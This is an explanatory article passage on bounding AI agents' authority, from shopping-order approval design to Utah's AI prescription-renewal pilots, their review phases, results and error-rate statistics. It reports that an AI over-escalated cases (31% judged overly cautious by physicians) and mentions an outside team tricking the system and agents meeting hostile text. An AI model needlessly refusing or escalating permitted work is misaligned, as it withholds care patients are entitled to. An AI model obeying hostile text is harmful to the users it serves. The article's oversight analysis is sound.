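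OpenAI recommends recording the agreed scope in a structured form, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, plus a space for free text. Software can easily enforce a maximum cost, but if the agent fills in the form, it is again restating the user's instruction. A requirement such as "gluten-free" has no field of its own, so it would go in the free-text space, where the safest approach would be to copy the user's sentence word for word.

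The checker then needs to read the log, ideally before it sees the agent's cart. If the user has sent several messages, it must also work out which requirements still apply. RealWorldShop suggests that this is difficult for models.

The user can help with that if the approval screen shows where the order differs from the request. For the grocery order, it might look like this:

| The user wrote | The order contains | Difference |
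|---|---|---|
| "a loaf of bread, gluten-free" | One Country Loaf, made with wheat flour | Not gluten-free |
| "two cartons of oat milk" | Two one-litre cartons of oat milk | None; the agent chose the size |
| "Keep it cheap" | $12 in total | None; the agent chose the cheapest of each |

Only the first row needs a decision, so the screen could put it at the top and collapse the others. The left column has to come from the saved message and the middle column from the shop.

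Developers can also give the agent separate permissions for repeating an order and for changing one. A tool for repeating orders could accept only the earlier order's number. With no way to enter items or quantities, the agent couldn't alter the order even if it misread the request or came across hostile text. To change anything, it would need a different tool, which could require the user's approval every time. Utah's prescription pilots similarly let the AI handle renewals but not dose changes.

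Repeating the last order works well for routine orders. But the shop may have changed the product or its price since then, so the tool should stop if the new order wouldn't be identical. Repeating an order also doesn't correct an outdated instruction.

When a change is necessary, the agent can propose it to the user. A useful proposal states what the user asked for, why the agent can't supply it, what the agent suggests instead, how long the offer lasts and what will happen if nobody replies. If the order would be hard to reverse, the agent should normally do nothing unless someone replies.

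The proposal has to reach someone with the authority to accept it, who may not be the person talking to the agent. IBM's documentation for developers of business agents includes a sample policy that requires a manager's approval for any order above $10,000. The agent tells the user about the rule, asks them to confirm that the manager has signed off, and then places the order. Because the agent takes the user's word for it, an employee who is in a hurry or misunderstood the question could approve a $12,000 order by typing "yes". It would be safer for the system to send the proposal straight to the manager and hold the order until the manager answers.

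## How do Utah's prescription pilots separate renewing a treatment from changing it?

In Utah, Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI each have a pilot in which an AI can renew a medicine that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, but any new medicine, dose or frequency has to come from a physician. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this limit applies throughout all three pilots, including later phases when renewals reach the pharmacy before a physician has reviewed them.

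The office, a state agency created in 2024, can let a company test an AI product for a limited time without following a specific state rule. In return, the company accepts limits, safeguards and regular reporting. The office is less willing to allow a test if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It started with renewals because the task is narrow.

Software can easily check that a renewal has the same drug, dose and frequency as the last prescription, but whether the patient should still be taking the medicine is much harder to tell. Lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, can harm a fetus, so renewing last year's prescription unchanged could be a serious mistake if the patient has since become pregnant.

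### Following one request

Suppose a patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day and has no refills left. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps below for handling her request to Doctronic. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

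1. *Identity*: she creates an account and an outside company verifies who she is, so she can't get extra supplies through several accounts.
2. *Label*: she photographs the bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.
3. *Prescription history*: Doctronic looks for a more recent prescription through Surescripts, a network that connects prescribers and pharmacies.
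4. *Questions*: the AI asks why she takes the medicine, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.
5. *Interactions*: the AI checks lisinopril against everything else she takes. A potassium supplement would be a warning sign, because the combination can raise potassium to a dangerous level.
6. *Recommendation or escalation*: the AI either recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a physician.
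7. *Physician*: in the first phase, a physician licensed in Utah reviews the recommendation before it goes to the pharmacy.
8. *Pharmacist*: the prescription arrives marked as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The patient can ask for a human physician at any point. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician, in person or by video, before she can get another.

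The third step can catch an outdated instruction. If her doctor raised the dose to 20 mg in March and she photographs the old 10 mg bottle, Surescripts should show the newer prescription, and the case goes to a physician.

If a patient's doctor told her to stop taking lisinopril, the AI may learn about it only if she mentions it, because stopping a medicine doesn't create a newer prescription. Her doctor's notes would probably show it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record, and weighed the advantages of access against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, lists improved requirements for health records among the changes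 to the pilot.

### Renewals, changes and cancellations at the pharmacy

American prescribers and pharmacies exchange electronic prescriptions through SCRIPT, a standard from the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs (NCPDP). SCRIPT also separates renewing a prescription from changing it, with a different message for each.

| Message | Who sends it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New prescription | Prescriber | Authorizes a medicine |
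| Renewal request | Pharmacy | Asks the prescriber to authorize more of the same medicine |
| Change request | Pharmacy | Asks the prescriber to alter a prescription, for example because the drug is out of stock |
| Cancellation | Prescriber | Asks the pharmacy to stop a prescription it has already received |

The prescriber approves a renewal request, denies it or replaces the prescription with another. The pharmacy confirms or refuses a cancellation, and might refuse because the patient has already collected the medicine.

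These messages probably don't enforce Utah's limit on the AI. In the lisinopril example, the request comes from the patient rather than a pharmacy, and Doctronic's physician didn't write the original prescription, so the renewal would most likely reach the pharmacy as a new prescription for the same drug and dose. If Doctronic's software entered 20 mg by mistake, the message would still be valid, and Doctronic's own checks, the reviewing physician or the pharmacist would have to catch the error.

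Cancellation has a similar gap. A cancellation message refers to one prescription, so if the patient's own doctor cancels the original after Doctronic has sent a renewal, the renewal would probably stay active unless the pharmacist notices that the two are connected.

### From full review to sampling

Doctronic's agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
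|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every case, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every case, afterwards |
| 3 | All later renewals | 5–10% of renewals each month, and a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The move from phase 1 to phase 2 is the biggest change, because physicians can no longer stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Pharmacists can still refuse to fill it if they notice the problem. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser phase 2 than the signed agreement does, with physicians checking only 10% of cases.

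The state has since tightened the condition for leaving phase 1, which was originally 250 cases across the whole pilot. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions before it can leave phase 1, and the office still has to approve the move. The stricter condition seems to date from around the launch, since Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it in January 2026.

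The agreement sorts Doctronic's medicines into at least nine classes. If these are the groups that the office uses, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can leave phase 1. That is a clear improvement on 250, but the classes are broad. The "metabolic" class, for example, includes medicines for diabetes, gout, osteoporosis and an underactive thyroid. A medicine that accounts for 2% of the renewals in its class would appear in only about five of the 250 prescriptions reviewed for that class.

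None of the pilots covers controlled substances, such as opioids. Doctronic's list started with 191 medicines, but the state later removed butalbital and flecainide. The state doesn't explain why in its FAQ, but neither seems routine to renew. Butalbital is a sedative in some headache pills and can cause dependence, while flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can trigger dangerous ones in some patients.

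The signed list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. A wrong renewal of either could cause bleeding, but a patient who runs out could have a stroke. Refusing every doubtful renewal would therefore also put patients at risk, whereas an agent can more safely decline to buy a non-refundable plane ticket.

Legion Health's narrower pilot covers only maintenance medicines for mental health, such as common antidepressants, and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

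Physicians must also agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. The target for the next 1,000 is more than 99%, or at most nine disagreements. Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with its AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, all from phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest, which went to a second physician. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases.

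The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians thought 31% of these escalations were overly cautious. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
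| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The published coverage describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 84% to 95%. With 500, the range would narrow to 88% to 93%.

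The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the other cases and had doubts about 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only 83% of the AI's recommendations (0.91 × 0.91).

Doctors disagree with each other, so some disagreement with the AI is normal. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but the seriousness of the disagreements matters more than their number. Two physicians might disagree about a missing lab result, but both would spot a dangerous dose. In a status update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk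 in reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" or lower, based on analyses that Doctronic supplied.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't know about a symptom it hadn't asked about. Similarly, a checker that sees only a shopping agent's account of a request can't tell if the agent has altered it. The state has started an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if its reviewers also questioned some patients or read their full health records.

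Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by the time of the status update. An outside team had tried to trick the system and found potential weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Some people had praised the service's 24-hour availability and support for several languages.

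Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could use the cases where the system was overly cautious to tune it to approve more renewals. The state office, however, welcomed caution in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious after physicians have reviewed 250 cases, those reviews no longer describe the system patients are using. The newly approved cases would also be ones the old system would have classed as doubtful, so they are probably riskier than average. It would be sensible to restart the count of reviewed cases after such a change.

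### What 250 cases can rule out

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up. If the AI makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 250 cases, that is about 1.2%, because a higher true rate would produce 250 clean cases in a row less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the limit.

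| Cases without a serious error | Upper 95% limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. The original plan for Doctronic's first two phases included 1,250 cases, which would give a much tighter limit on the error rate, but the last 1,000 patients would get their medicine before anyone had reviewed the AI's decision.

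Counting by group has a similar effect. If nine groups each had 250 clean cases, the combined limit would be about 0.13%, but the limit for each group would still be 1.2%. The combined figure is of little use to someone taking a blood thinner if most of the 2,250 cases involved allergy tablets and vitamins.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physicians find every serious error. If they find only half, the limit for 250 cases doubles to about 2.4%. Missed errors are a concern because the physicians see the AI's recommendation before they decide, much like the nurses who did primed double-checks in the hospital study.

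In phase 1, a renewal reaches the pharmacy only if a physician approves it, so the absence of harm shows how safe the AI and the physician are together. To estimate how safe the AI would be alone, the state needs to count as errors the dangerous recommendations that physicians stopped.

Sampling in phase 3 is even less likely to catch rare errors. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month, makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, and physicians review 10% of its decisions. The physicians would have about a 10% chance of seeing an error in a given month and about a 70% chance over a year. In that year, roughly 12 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. Complaints and reports from pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner, so phase 3 relies on them heavily.

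### When the AI may start a treatment

The state's agreement with Nolla Health allows the AI to start a treatment, which the other three can't do. A patient photographs their face from five angles, and the AI scores the acne and chooses a medicine. The system has no earlier prescription to compare the order with, so it can't use "same drug, same dose" as a test.

The pilot instead limits which treatments the AI can prescribe and which patients can receive them. The AI may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects. Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, exclude patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne is severe. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*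 (2026), Zach Boyd, the director of the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes acne as very common and comparatively low-risk.

Human review starts out stricter than it was for renewals. In the first stage, two independent physicians have to approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy, whereas Doctronic's renewals went to a second physician only when the first had doubts. In the next stage, physicians review every case after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. In the last stage, they review at least 10% of cases each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

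To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and the AI must not have missed any hard stops, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) by Holland & Knight, a law firm that reviewed the agreements.

The 95% target is lower than Legion's 98%, which seems reasonable because physicians may prefer different creams for the same patient without either choice being dangerous. The rule on hard stops matters more for safety, but its value depends on how many excluded patients try to use the service. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI stops all 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients, by the same calculation as before. The state could get a better estimate by testing the system with several hundred made-up patients who should all be refused.

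Nolla must report a critical failure or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. Its AI then loses permission to prescribe on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

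Their main argument was that a renewal is itself a medical decision, because someone must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and whether the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians, a professional association, made a similar point in its own letter, adding that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

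The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to ask about side effects and interactions, and that it couldn't change treatment plans. The department also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot's plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the pilot's data.

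Physician review is a good reason not to suspend phase 1, but the objection still applies to later phases, in which the AI would do the reassessment alone. Ordinary renewals also don't always meet the standard the board describes, which weakens its argument. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is right, a system that asks every patient about side effects might be safer than ordinary practice. The published results don't show whether it is, because they compare the AI with its reviewers, not with ordinary practice.

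The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The state now shows new proposals to the group before approving them, which partly addresses the board's complaint about being left out.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who is a member of Utah's advisory group on AI in healthcare, raised different concerns in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

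The state has addressed part of the first concern. Patients keep their right to sue, companies need insurance or enough money to cover claims, and every prescription names a licensed physician. But Doctronic's agreement also protects that physician from some state disciplinary action if they rely on the AI and have no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still bring a malpractice claim, but the named physician is less accountable to the state than one at an ordinary clinic would be.

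Utah's changes to Doctronic's pilot have mostly made it stricter so far. Doctronic, however, hopes to add injectable diabetes medicines and reduce unnecessary escalations. The state intends its agreements to give companies no incentive to escalate less, but Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch and would have such an incentive if it earned the fee only when a renewal went through.

### Where the pilots stand

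Doctronic appears to have spent its whole first term in phase 1. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, still described a physician approving every recommendation.

That 12-month term, which began when the agreement was signed in late October 2025, has now run out. Doctronic had to request any extension at least 30 days before the end. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* allows two. On November 25, 2026, the office's FAQ still listed October 2026 as the end of the pilot and mentioned neither an extension nor a refusal. If the office didn't extend the agreement, the ordinary rules apply again and the AI can no longer authorize renewals, though Doctronic's physicians could presumably still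 write them.

Legion's current phase is also unclear, because the state's summary sets out the targets but not the company's progress towards them.

The state announced the August AI and Nolla agreements on October 5, 2026, so both are at an early stage. August AI will renew medicines for adults whose condition is stable, after a prescriber reviews each renewal. Like Doctronic, it checks each request against Surescripts, and also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight. A fifth company, Expect Fitness, will use AI to plan pelvic floor exercises and won't prescribe anything. The state's slides for the board mention about 40 more proposals waiting for evaluation.
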